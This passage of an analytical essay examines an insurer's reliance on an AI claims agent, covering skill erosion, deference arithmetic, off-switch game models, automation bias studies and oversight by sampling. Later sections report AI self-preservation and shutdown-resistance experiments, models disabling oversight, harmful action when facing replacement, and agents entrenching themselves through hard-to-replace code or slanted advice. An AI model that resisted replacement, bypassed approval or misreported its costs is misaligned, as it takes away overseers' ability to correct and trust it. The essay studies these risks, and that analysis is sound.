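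The forgetting rates are doubtful too. Park and colleagues took one of them, 0.02 a week, from the Polish colonoscopy study, so that study cannot also serve as independent support for the model. The rate reproduces the study's 21% relative drop over 12 weeks, but one measurement can't show that skill keeps declining at the same rate. If it did so for three years, the doctors would find adenomas in about 1% of unaided examinations instead of 28.4%, which is hard to believe of experienced doctors who look at bowels every working day.

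Another rate comes from students who had used GPT-4 and scored 17% lower in an unaided exam than students who had not. They may have learned less rather than lost a skill. The model also fits school mathematics scores from 15 countries quite well, with internet use as a proxy for delegation, but the paper acknowledges that this cannot establish the cause.

### Skills that an organisation can afford to lose

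People have always given up skills when machines made them unnecessary, mostly without regret. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept this, giving handwriting and manual gear changes as examples. The accountants at AccComp were happy to stop doing fixed-asset accounting and used the time for other work. It would have been odd to make them keep practising the task for seven years purely out of respect for the craft when a program did it without mistakes.

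But such losses are harmless only if nobody has to check the machine's work or take over from it. AccComp's accountants had to do both, since they were legally responsible for reports they could no longer assess, and in 2015 they had to produce the reports themselves. At the insurer, nobody needs to be able to add up a repair bill by hand, but someone must be able to tell flood damage from an old leak. Otherwise the managers cannot find out which of the agent's refusals were wrong.

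It is hard to know in advance which skills belong in which group, as Penttinen told Athow, because circumstances change. Calculating depreciation by hand was arguably an obsolete skill at AccComp until the firm withdrew FAMSyst, a decision about computer systems that had nothing to do with depreciation. The skill then suddenly became essential. An organisation that wants to keep the option of withdrawal therefore has to ask which skills it would need afterwards, which may be ones that nobody there uses today.

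An organisation can also leave a skill to others and buy it when necessary, as AccComp did when it hired the consultants. This is reasonable if several companies sell the skill. But AccComp had to buy it from the supplier whose product it had just dropped, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that skill erosion gives a supplier more bargaining power in this way.

Automating the routine work and keeping a few senior people for the difficult judgements could weaken those people's judgement. Penttinen doubts that the two kinds of work can be separated neatly, because he thinks people gain much of their insight from tedious detail. If he is right, a senior claims handler who settles no ordinary claims for three years will gradually become worse at judging unusual ones.

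## Why managers stop overriding a system that knows more than they do

A senior claims handler who no longer settles ordinary claims may still review the decisions of the insurer's AI agent. Suppose each claim has one right answer, pay or refuse, and she would get 80% right on her own while the agent gets 95% right. Suppose also that her errors are independent of the agent's, so the claims it gets wrong are no harder for her than any others. What should she do when she disagrees with it?

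### The arithmetic of a disagreement

Over 1,000 claims, the possibilities work out like this.

| | Manager right | Manager wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent right | 760 | 190 |
| Agent wrong | 40 | 10 |

They disagree on 230 claims, and the agent is right on 190 of them, or about 83%. If she knows nothing else about the claim, she should let the agent's decision stand. Overriding it every time would correct 40 errors and introduce 190.

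But if she sensibly defers every time, all 40 errors she noticed go through. Her review then changes nothing, so the insurer could stop paying her salary without making more mistakes.

If the manager's accuracy falls to 65% through lack of practice, the agent is right in 0.3325/0.365, or about 91%, of their disagreements. Her reason to defer gets stronger as her judgement gets worse, even if she is conscientious and understands the odds perfectly.

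A real manager usually knows more than just that she disagrees with the agent. For example, if she is right in 97% of cases involving burst pipes, she should override the agent on burst pipes. But to know how often she is right, she needs to find out how her past disagreements turned out, and a manager who always defers may never find out.

Whether the manager should override the system also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose half of all claims deserve refusal, so that the 83% applies whichever way the two disagree. She should then override a refusal if wrongly refusing a claim does more than 4.75 times as much harm as wrongly paying one (190 divided by 40). Once her accuracy has fallen to 65%, she should override only if wrongly refusing does more than ten times as much harm.

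Most claims are honest, however, and this changes the answer. Suppose that one claim in ten should be refused, and that the agent is 95% accurate and the manager 80% accurate on good and bad claims alike. Out of 10,000 claims, the agent wrongly refuses 450, of which the manager would pay 360. It rightly refuses 950, of which she would wrongly pay 190. So when the agent refuses a claim that she would pay, it is right only 35% of the time, and she should override it. A manager who has heard only that the agent is 95% accurate will defer too often in these cases, which are the ones the insurer's customers complain about. If her accuracy drops to 65%, the agent is right in 53% of these cases, and she should defer to it.

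All of this counts a decision as right by the manager's own standard, which the agent may not share. Suppose that its supplier has tuned it to hold down payments, and that this spoils a tenth of the decisions it would otherwise get right. Its accuracy by her standard is then 85.5%. If half of all claims deserve refusal, it still wins about 60% of disagreements against a manager who is right 80% of the time, and 76% against one who is right 65% of the time. An agent can evidently serve someone else's aims quite often before she would do better by following her own view every time. (Whether a system might use its private knowledge for such an end deliberately is a matter for the next section.)

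### Formal and real authority

The manager could also look into each claim until she knew as much as the agent. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why she may decide not to. They distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). Their agent is a human subordinate, such as a division manager who reports to a chief executive.

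In the model, a principal can approve one of several projects, which all look alike at first. Some would do serious harm, so nobody wants to choose blindly. By making an effort, the principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. Here α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match. She accepts his recommendation because αB is better than nothing.

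The agent therefore decides in effect with probability (1 − E)e, although the principal could overrule him at any time. Her expected payoff is

u = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her effort. She does best to keep learning until a little more knowledge costs as much as it brings in:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

The left side is the benefit of being informed. It equals B minus αeB, where αeB is what she would get on average by accepting whatever the agent recommends. As e rises, she gets more without learning anything, so being informed is worth less to her and she learns less.

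To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose α is 0.8 and the marginal cost of learning rises steadily from zero to B, so that E = 1 − αe.

| Agent informed (e) | Principal informed (E) | Agent decides in effect | Principal's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.58B |
| 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.79B |

The principal is more than a third better off but loses most of her control. She learns even less when the agent is more loyal. If α were 1 and e were 0.95, she would be informed only 5% of the time and the agent would decide in 90% of cases.

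Aghion and Tirole also show that real authority moves to the subordinate when the principal has too many people to supervise or must decide too quickly to do more than a cursory check. The insurer's manager with sixty files waiting has both problems.

Aghion and Tirole's model needs some adjustment for an AI agent. A human subordinate works harder to find good projects if he expects his boss to leave him alone, so a boss who stays uninformed gets more initiative from him. An AI agent handling an insurer's claims presumably doesn't reduce its effort when managers overrule it, so the insurer gains less from its managers' ignorance. The model also treats each decision separately, with both sides starting out ignorant. But the claims agent keeps its notes from one claim to the next, while the insurer's experienced handlers leave. Over three years, the agent becomes more likely to know the best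 option (e rises) and learning gets harder for the managers. Both changes reduce the managers' effort to inform themselves (E).

A principal who can't judge a project can still demand information about it. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a principal who refuses to approve any project until the agent has shown that it isn't harmful. This works only if she can verify what he shows her. The insurer could refuse to uphold any exception not backed by a contract, a letter or a survey report. A summary written by the agent wouldn't be enough, however fluent, because the insurer would have to take it on trust.

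### Models of an AI system that can act without waiting

Aghion and Tirole study how much a principal will leave to her agent. Three models from AI research are about when an AI system should leave a decision to its principal. In all three, the system's only objective is to benefit her.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot, which can stand for any AI system, considering an action worth U to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The human knows U, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value of U is.

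Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to a human and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 7, because a rational human stops the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot considers both a good and a bad result possible.

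If the human chooses wrongly one time in five, waiting is worth 5, which is still better than acting. But if the robot learns enough to be 95% sure the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting only 7.5, so a robot devoted to the human's interests would bypass her. The accuracies and the conclusion are the same as in the claims example.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

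Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

A robot has reason to wait for a human's decision if waiting is better than its best alternative. How much it gains by waiting depends on how likely she is to allow the action, how steeply that likelihood rises as the action gets better (a rough measure of her rationality), and how likely she is to overrule the robot's best guess. As the robot learns, its uncertainty about the action's value shrinks towards zero, and so does its reason to wait. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is nearly certain what it should do, and the child's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

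Managers who can't tell a pointless exception from a sensible one may give an agent little reason to defer to them. The finding that an uncertain agent will let people switch it off applies only if those people know something about what they want that the agent has not yet learned, and can recognise it in the case at hand. A designer could keep the agent artificially uncertain, but this would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of options it has to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later version of the model, finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the agent will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

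*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who knows what she values and gives a robot an order each round. The robot infers her values from her orders and may disobey. If she always gave the best order, the best robot would always obey, but if she sometimes errs, a robot that acts on a good estimate of her values does better than one that follows every order. In the long run, it obeys only when her order is the best one, so it would obey a manager who is right 80% of the time about 80% of the time.

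A robot that disobeys only her mistakes is attractive, but it needs the right list of things she might care about. In simulations with ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues found that a robot that lacked some of them obeyed less than it should and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Robots with irrelevant extra features erred on the side of obedience. Suppose the claims agent's model of its managers includes cost, speed and fraud but leaves out the distress of a family with a ruined kitchen. When a manager orders it to pay because of that distress, it will treat the order as a mistake. Three years of data will not fix this, because the agent has no way to represent the distress.

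Milli and colleagues suggest a test. For an initial period, the robot obeys every order but also works out what it would have done after seeing only that order. It should agree with nearly all sensible orders at that stage if it uses the inference method they recommend. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying.

Both of these models assume that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code for the job is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

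| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. So even a perfectly loyal assistant working for a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without asking, because each knows something the other doesn't.

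Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, the AI can always wait for the human without making the outcome worse. They also prove that the AI never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. This second result applies to an insurer whose last four handlers know nothing about claims that isn't also in the agent's notes. The agent therefore has a good reason to consult managers only if they know something relevant that it doesn't.

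Giving the human a little more information can make the assistant defer to her less often. In a variant of the file example, the assistant waits every time when the person can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, the assistant waits less often under the best plan, although the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Allowing the assistant to send a few more messages can have the same effect. If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her without loss. Partial communication, such as a one-line reason for refusing a claim, does not guarantee this.

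These results don't predict what a claims agent will do, because present-day agents don't solve such games before they act, and the insurer can withhold the power to pay or refuse without approval. The models also leave out the time that a manager spends on each approval. But managers reason in a similar way when they decide which claims the agent may settle alone. As the agent learns more, they will usually have reason to let it settle more claims alone, even if it doesn't resist anyone.

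### Whether people catch the errors

The manager in the arithmetic defers because the odds favour it, but real people may defer even when they shouldn't. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

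*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another medical study, found a much smaller effect. Pathology experts made their own estimates before they saw the AI's. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong judgement after right advice in 29. The two studies' results are closer than they look, because the 560 include every assessment where the AI was right, while the mammography figures cover only wrong suggestions. Estimating first may also have protected the pathologists. Time pressure did not change how often they gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

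People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with US military cadets at West Point. Automation bias appeared in 9.0% of cases among the public and 3.9% among the cadets, and both groups were more likely to dismiss correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides were mistakes.

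That experiment also compared different ways of presenting the advice. With one, people followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With another, they followed correct advice more often (77.4%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%). The presentation changed how often people agreed with the AI but not how well they told good advice from bad. If an insurer ordered its managers to override the AI more often, they would probably override more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

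*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers with errors. When participants were paid for accuracy, they relied on the AI less and overrode it more often, though a large effect remained. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it.

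These are mostly single judgements, while an agent's work has many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, each with 12 people, on how users review what an AI agent has done. Existing summaries of the agent's steps were long and made errors hard to find. A new interface helped people find errors faster but gave them more false confidence. People also accepted a wrong result because the process behind it looked reasonable, and a manager who approves an agent's work after reading its reasons could make the same mistake.

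Rare errors may be even harder to catch. The radiologists in Dratsch's study received wrong suggestions on 12 of the last 40 scans, while the insurer's agent is wrong on one claim in twenty. Patrick Hall, an AI officer at George Washington University's business school, said in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that if a reviewer finds nothing wrong day after day, "your brain will tune out". This is his opinion about bank staff, but it fits what researchers have long reported from aviation.

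By contrast, a trial in ordinary medical practice found little sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that helped prepare consultations. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that professionals who examine the patient themselves may keep their own judgement, but the insurer's managers never see the kitchen floor. The trial also doesn't establish whether the doctors would have caught the chatbot's mistakes.

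None of these experiments involved managers who had supervised one agent for years. Together, the results suggest that people catch some errors, often fewer than half in the studies that counted them directly, and that the rate depends heavily on the task.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes experiments in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation was simple, such as a highlighted path, people followed wrong answers less often. A complicated explanation of a hard maze made no difference, nor did a simple explanation of an easy one. In their literature review, *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn that detailed explanations can overload users and make them defer more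 to the AI.

Anyone can check a highlighted path through a maze by looking at it. When the system explains a refusal by referring to one of the insurer's old exceptions, the explanation may be just as easy to read, but it doesn't help the manager verify the refusal.

Some designs try to make people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on people who reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts. People missed the fewest errors with a prompt about the plan's assumptions and the most with a what-if prompt. The difference between those two prompts was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from no prompt.

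Another option is to hide the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 questions that were hard for the AI. Showing them its top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, with no significant gain where it was wrong. When people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers, both this difference and the benefit disappeared. Before showing a handler the agent's decision, the insurer could ask her whether a photograph shows flood damage. Her answer would be independent, but it would take her time.

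### Checking results without matching the agent's knowledge

Managers can probably control the agent without knowing as much as it does. People often judge experts whose work they don't understand. A homeowner who can't lay tiles can see whether the roof leaks. The insurer can count the complaints that an ombudsman upholds, have an expert examine a sample of claims, or run a second system over the same files. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) lists three main ways to oversee AI agents: real-time monitoring, steering, and auditing after the event.

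Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement they call contingent delegation. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal evaluates the result and reverses it if the loss is larger than the cost of reversal. This saves her a great deal of time and still stops disasters, but it lets small harms stand. If reopening a claim costs an insurer €3,000, no single wrongly refused claim of €2,000 is worth reopening, even when there are several hundred of them. Managers who judge results this way therefore need to add up the losses from each type of decision.

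Random sampling is a good way to check the agent's refusals. A manager can't spend a day on every file, but an outside surveyor can spend a day on each of 100 refusals chosen at random. If 5% of refusals are wrong, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one wrong refusal, and the estimated error rate will usually be within about four percentage points of the true rate. The surveyor needs far less knowledge than the agent because he has much more time for each claim.

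This check often misses rare errors. If one claim in 2,000 goes badly wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 5% chance of including one. The insurer would need to sample about 6,000 claims for a 95% chance. It can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from claims where a mistake would be expensive, if someone can guess which claims those are.

Slow harms may be common but show up too late. A customer who feels cheated may not leave until renewal, and by then the agent has treated thousands of others the same way. Other harms are never recorded as harms. If a family accepts a wrongful refusal and pays to repair its own floor, the insurer's figures look the same as if the agent had prevented a fraud. A surveyor could distinguish the two cases, but someone counting complaints could not.

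A second system is cheap enough to run as a check on every claim. If both systems are 95% accurate and make independent errors, the first gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, and the second disagrees with it on 475 of those, leaving 25 errors unnoticed. The second also wrongly disagrees with 475 correct claims, so people have 950 claims to review instead of 10,000.

That result depends almost entirely on the two systems making errors independently. If the second system repeats 60% of the first one's errors, 300 get through instead of 25. Shared errors are likely if both systems use the same underlying model, learned from the same closed claims or read the same notes. A checker may also accept what it should be checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether a language model that audits software for security flaws relies too much on its own scanning tool's assurances, much as people do with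 automated advice.

Researchers on scalable oversight look for ways to let people check AI models more capable than themselves. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* reports two experiments with simple methods, in which the evaluators knew the model was usually but not always correct. The methods had no overall advantage. The paper also reanalyses earlier, more encouraging work and finds that the evaluators probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't. This agrees with Garber and colleagues' proof, and it gives the insurer a reason to keep some handlers who deal directly with customers and repairers.

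A sample would probably have exposed the wrongful water-damage refusals within weeks, since they are common and a surveyor can judge them from photographs and a visit. Claims from the river valley are much harder to check. There are few of them, the damage shows up late, and a second agent that learned from the same closed claims would apply the same rule about waiting. An outside surveyor who didn't know the valley might even mark the second survey as a mistake.

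## Whether knowledge gives the system power to stay in place

Rulers have long struggled to control officials who know more than they do. The sociologist Max Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy*, an essay published in 1922, that a political master facing trained officials is like a "dilettante" facing an "expert". He thought this was equally true of kings and elected parliaments. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, but they failed because his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas.

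### Officials and slaves

Weber thought officials deliberately protect this advantage by keeping what they know secret and by resisting when a parliament tries to learn things from its own experts. He thought an absolute monarch was in a weaker position with his officials than a constitutional king, because the monarch depended on them for all his information, while the king could check what his officials told him against public criticism.

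But Weber denied that being indispensable is enough to make anyone powerful. In societies where free men thought work dishonourable, slaves were at least as indispensable as modern officials, and they held no power. He also observed that a bureaucracy will work for almost anybody who gains control of it, so an occupying army only has to change the top officials. A monarch could easily get rid of an awkward official, because plenty of others were waiting for promotion.

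So the claims agent could be indispensable to the insurer and still do exactly as it is told. Frederick's officials could frustrate him because they both carried out his orders and told him how things were going. The agent is in a similar position if managers learn about claims only from its summaries. If the managers also hear from customers, repairers and an outside surveyor, they are more like the constitutional king.

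### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, reduced the subject to a pair of equations. For two people or groups, A and B,

P_ab = D_ba  
P_ba = D_ab

In Emerson's account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and vice versa. B depends on A more if B cares a lot about something A can provide, and less if B can get it elsewhere. Emerson didn't specify exactly how these two factors determine dependence. He defined power as the amount of resistance A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. This power becomes visible only when A demands something that B doesn't want to give.

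An insurer can therefore depend heavily on its agent for years without anybody using the power this creates. The supplier could use it to demand a higher price, or an employee could use it to keep his job. Whether the agent itself could ever make such a demand is a separate question.

Emerson derived four changes that would make an unequal relation more equal. They work differently on a supplier and on an AI agent.

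| Change | With the supplier | With the agent itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The insurer cares less about what it receives | It accepts slower claims handling | The same |
| The insurer finds another source | It brings in a rival supplier | It uses people or another system |
| The other side cares more about what the insurer offers | It becomes the supplier's showcase customer | No obvious equivalent |
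| The other side loses its alternatives | Insurers bargain as a group | No obvious equivalent |

The last two changes work only on someone who wants something. An insurer can keep a valuable clerk loyal with a title and a pay rise, but it has nothing comparable to offer an AI claims agent.

Emerson also described a response he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its values so that giving in hurts less, though the imbalance remains. If the insurer's managers came to regard the water-damage refusals as sound financial discipline, they would feel better about the agent but depend on it just as much.

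### The repairmen in the tobacco factories

The French sociologist Michel Crozier studied a small group of workers with this sort of power in several factories of the state tobacco monopoly, according to *Michel Crozier's Long March*. Rules there settled almost everything in advance, including who did which job, but machine breakdowns were the main exception. Only the maintenance workers, about a dozen in each workshop, could repair the machines, and they kept repair a matter of personal skill. Manuals and drawings disappeared from the factories. Production workers suffered when a machine stopped, so they needed to stay on good terms with the maintenance workers, whom the workshop supervisors could not control.

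Crozier concluded in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his 1964 book, that people who control a remaining source of uncertainty gain power over those it affects, and gain more if there are few other such sources. Experts are therefore strongest in a closely regulated organisation, as long as nobody can reduce the experts' own work to rules. If an insurer standardised everything except the agent's private exceptions, whoever understood those exceptions would become very important.

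Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, turned this idea into a theory about departments. They proposed that a department gains power if it copes with uncertainty on behalf of others, is hard to replace, and is central to their work. Being hard to replace isn't enough, because an agent could be the only one able to do a task that matters little to the insurer's other work.

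The evidence for the theory is mixed. In his 1989 memoir *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson recalls that his team tested it in small breweries and packaging factories and got clear results. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argued that the theory, like earlier ones, could be criticised for neglecting the processes by which power works. All this research is about people, and none of it shows that software in the same position would gain power.

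Crozier's repairmen also had intentions of their own. In a passage quoted by AcaWiki's *The bureaucratic phenomenon*, he complains that earlier theorists treated workers as hands or as hearts and forgot that a worker also has a head and is "free to play his own game". The repairmen were evidently playing one, since the manuals are unlikely to have gone missing by accident.

### A manager who makes himself expensive to replace

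The economics paper *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) models how a manager might deliberately make himself hard to replace. He may choose company investments that are worth much more under him than under anyone else, because the owners will then find it costly to dismiss him and he can ask for more pay or more freedom.

Suppose he can spend €10 million on either of two projects (the figures are invented).

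| | Project A | Project B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value under the present manager | €14m | €12.5m |
| Value under the best successor | €13m | €9m |
| Most extra pay he can demand | €1m | €3.5m |

The owners should want project A, which leaves them at least €3 million ahead even if he takes all the extra pay he can. Project B could leave them €1 million behind. But once they have spent the money on B, dismissing him gets them only €9 million, and keeping him gets them at least as much. He can secure his job this way only if they leave the choice to him or can't tell the projects apart, which is the problem of real authority described in the last section.

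An AI agent that designs procedures or writes code is in some ways in the same position as this manager. It chooses how to do the work, and some choices will suit it better than they would suit any successor. It doesn't draw a salary, so its advantage over a successor instead increases the harm that the organisation will tolerate before replacing it. In the earlier calculation, the insurer would tolerate up to €1.05 million of harm. If the agent rebuilt the claims procedures in a way that raised its lead over a newcomer from €100,000 to €150,000 a month, that limit would rise to €1.35 million.

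A rival model may handle a tangled script as easily as the model that wrote it. If so, the comparison fails, because the script doesn't make the original model harder to replace. Code whose purpose depends on facts that no file contains is more likely to protect the original model's position.

### Entrenchment by accident

Unlike Shleifer and Vishny's manager, an AI agent could entrench itself without having a motive to do so. Developers often train agents by scoring the results of their work and strengthening whatever behaviour scored well. If the score leaves out how easily someone else could take over the work, training will favour behaviour that slightly improves the results, even when it makes a handover much harder.

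Suppose the agent can write either of two scripts to match invoices to jobs. Any engineer could maintain the plain one. The complicated one saves another €1,000 a month but would add €60,000 to the cost of replacing the agent. An agent trained only to match invoices will tend to write the complicated one.

The complicated script can be the right choice for the insurer. If there is a 10% chance each year that the insurer will replace the agent, the script costs it an expected €6,000 a year and saves €12,000. Above a 20% chance, the insurer would do better with the plain script. But the agent's score doesn't depend on that chance, so the agent would write the same script either way.

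People can add to the problem by correcting the agent. Crozier noticed that when a rule failed in a rigid organisation, people made it more detailed instead of dropping it. If the insurer adds an exception after every complaint, each correction makes the present agent a little better and leaves its successor with more to learn. After three years, the managers could have entrenched the agent simply by maintaining it conscientiously.

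### People who defend the system

Some employees will have good reasons to want the agent to stay. The engineers who understand its workflow file are in a similar position to Crozier's repairmen, and they might be slow to write a manual. The executive who chose the agent may have staked his reputation on it. Shleifer and Vishny's model applies directly to him, since he could pick a system that only his own team knows how to run. Others simply like the tool, as some Pentagon staff did when they delayed replacing Claude.

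The supplier has the most obvious interest in keeping the system in place. It can restrict exports, train the customer's staff only on its own product, or tell managers that leaving is riskier than it is. It might even tune the agent to speak well of itself when someone asks about alternatives, in which case the agent would be defending its position without having any aim of its own to stay.

None of this requires bad faith. An engineer who warns that replacing him would cause months of errors may be protecting his job, but he may also be right.

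### The argument that most goals give a reason to stay

An AI system might also act to avoid replacement itself. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, because it can do little to achieve the goal once someone switches it off.

Replacement complicates the argument, because a successor may pursue the same goal. A system that chooses whatever best serves its goal would resist only if

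q(V_stay − V_replaced) > c

where q is how much its resistance raises the chance of staying, V_stay and V_replaced are what happens in each case by the standard of its own goal, and c is what resisting costs by the same standard.

Suppose the goal an agent actually learned in training is to keep payouts low. It would hold them at €2 million a month, while its planned successor would pay €2.3 million. Over a year, replacement would be €3.6 million worse by the agent's standard, so even a 10% chance of preventing it would be worth €360,000. The agent would gain nothing by resisting a successor that paid the same amount, and would have a reason to help with the changeover if the successor paid less.

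By this reasoning, a system has most reason to resist when managers want to replace it because they disagree with its goals, which is also when they most need to be able to replace it. An insurer that only wanted the same service from a cheaper supplier would have less to worry about.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) put part of the argument in mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a much simplified case, an agent can either let itself be switched off or stay on and choose one of three outcomes. If we assign a random value to each of the four endings, being switched off is best one time in four, so three quarters of possible goals favour staying on. If the agent can choose from 99 outcomes by staying on, 99% of possible goals favour doing so.

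One objection is that developers don't assign goals at random. They train systems towards particular behaviour, including accepting correction, and a count of all possible goals doesn't show which ones training produces. A goal may also be too narrow to give a system any reason to stay in place. For example, an agent that aims only to decide the claim in front of it correctly gains nothing from remaining in use afterwards.

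In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) accepted for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random. He found that rational agents would lean towards choices that preserve their desires and keep later options open, but he found no general bias towards self-preservation as such. This is less than the usual argument claims, and he judged that these leanings only weakly support predictions of catastrophe. His result is less comforting for an insurer that wants to change what its agent pursues, because an agent that preserves its desires would have a reason to prevent the change.

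The argument also barely covers the system's opportunities to interfere. A claims agent that can only pay, refuse or refer claims has few ways to interfere with a supplier contract, but it would have more if it also wrote the code, kept the records and advised managers on its own replacement.

### How AI systems have behaved in tests

There is some evidence that models will interfere with people's control over them. In the experiments already mentioned, models told to succeed "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight. Anthropic (2025) also reported in *Agentic Misalignment* that models from several developers sometimes acted harmfully towards a simulated company when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals, though it knew of no such case in real use.

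Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could carry on, in some cases despite an instruction to allow it. This looks like Omohundro's argument in practice, but the models may have misunderstood, since they were also told to finish the tasks. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, examined that possibility and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. A system set on its own survival would presumably have kept resisting. Still, a model with no such aim could resist shutdown if a manager's instructions were unclear.

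Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised research of this kind more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared it with early attempts to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. In their view, many studies of AI scheming lack proper control conditions and describe models' behaviour in words that assume human motives.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may act out what seems to be a story about a rebellious machine, so good and bad results are both hard to interpret.

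Developers now publish their own risk assessments. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, rated the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not negligible. Much smaller harms would trouble an insurer. A model that is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe could still give the insurer's managers a slanted account of what replacing it would cost.

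### Telling the causes apart

To find out why its agent has become hard to replace, the insurer would have to change one thing at a time and see what happens, because it can't tell from a tangled script alone.

| What the insurer changes | Accident of training | People defending the system | The system avoiding replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It tells the agent that a replacement is planned | No change in the agent's work | No change, unless someone has tuned the agent to respond | Work becomes harder to hand over |
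| It removes interested staff and the supplier from the decision | No change | Obstacles shrink | No change |
| It scores the agent on ease of handover | Work becomes easier to hand over | Little change in what people withhold | Improvement may be limited to work that someone checks |

The insurer could test the first change by giving copies of the agent the same forty programming jobs. It would tell one copy that a system with the same targets will replace it next month, tell another that the replacement will pay more claims, and send a third an irrelevant notice about an office move. Engineers who didn't know which copy had written which script would then measure how long it took them to change each one.

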